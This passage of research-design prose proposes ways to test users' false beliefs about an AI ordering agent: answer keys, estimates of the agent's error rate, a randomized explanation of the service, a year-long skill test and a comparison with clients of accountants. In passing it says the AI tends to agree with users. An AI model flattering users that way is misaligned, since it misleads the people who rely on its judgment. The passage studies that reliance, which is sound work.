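For half of the statements, the mistaken answer is "disagree", because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. The answer key must also fit the service. For example, the second statement is false if the company never reuses what customers type, and the fourth might be true if the AI is intent-aligned.

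Researchers should not rely on the scale alone. The original version sometimes flagged people wrongly, so researchers should also ask a sample of users to explain their answers. They should ask users to estimate a number as well, such as how many of the agent's next 100 orders will be wrong, and compare the estimate with the agent's records. This would identify people who underestimate the agent as well as those who overestimate it.

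The hypothesis would gain support if a substantial share of users still held false beliefs about purpose or fit after follow-up questions, and if those users checked the AI less than others who gave it similar work. With 400 users, researchers could estimate a share of 20% to within about 4 percentage points. To test whether the beliefs cause the behaviour, they could show a random half of the users a short explanation of how the service earns money, why it tends to agree with users and what it has got wrong, then record what everyone delegates and checks over the next three months. If scores fell but people delegated and checked as before, the misconception would be real but would explain little of their behaviour.

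Other results would count against the comparison with trial participants. Users might judge most statements correctly and delegate anyway, like the people who knew the risks of chatbots but could not afford therapy. Their errors might disappear after a few weeks of feedback, or they might mostly expect too little. In any of these cases, better explanations of what the service is for would be the wrong remedy.

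The statement about keeping a skill needs a longer test. Buyers could place 50 practice orders without the agent, predict how well they would do after a year of delegating, and repeat the exercise when the year is over. If they did much worse than they had predicted, they would have misjudged how delegating would affect their skill, even if the agent had made no mistakes.

Researchers should also give a version of the scale to people who delegate to a human professional, such as an accountant. Clients may think their accountant's work no longer needs checking, or forget how to do their own taxes. If they make the same errors as often as AI users do, the misconception is a general feature of delegation, and AI matters mainly because it lets people delegate much more.
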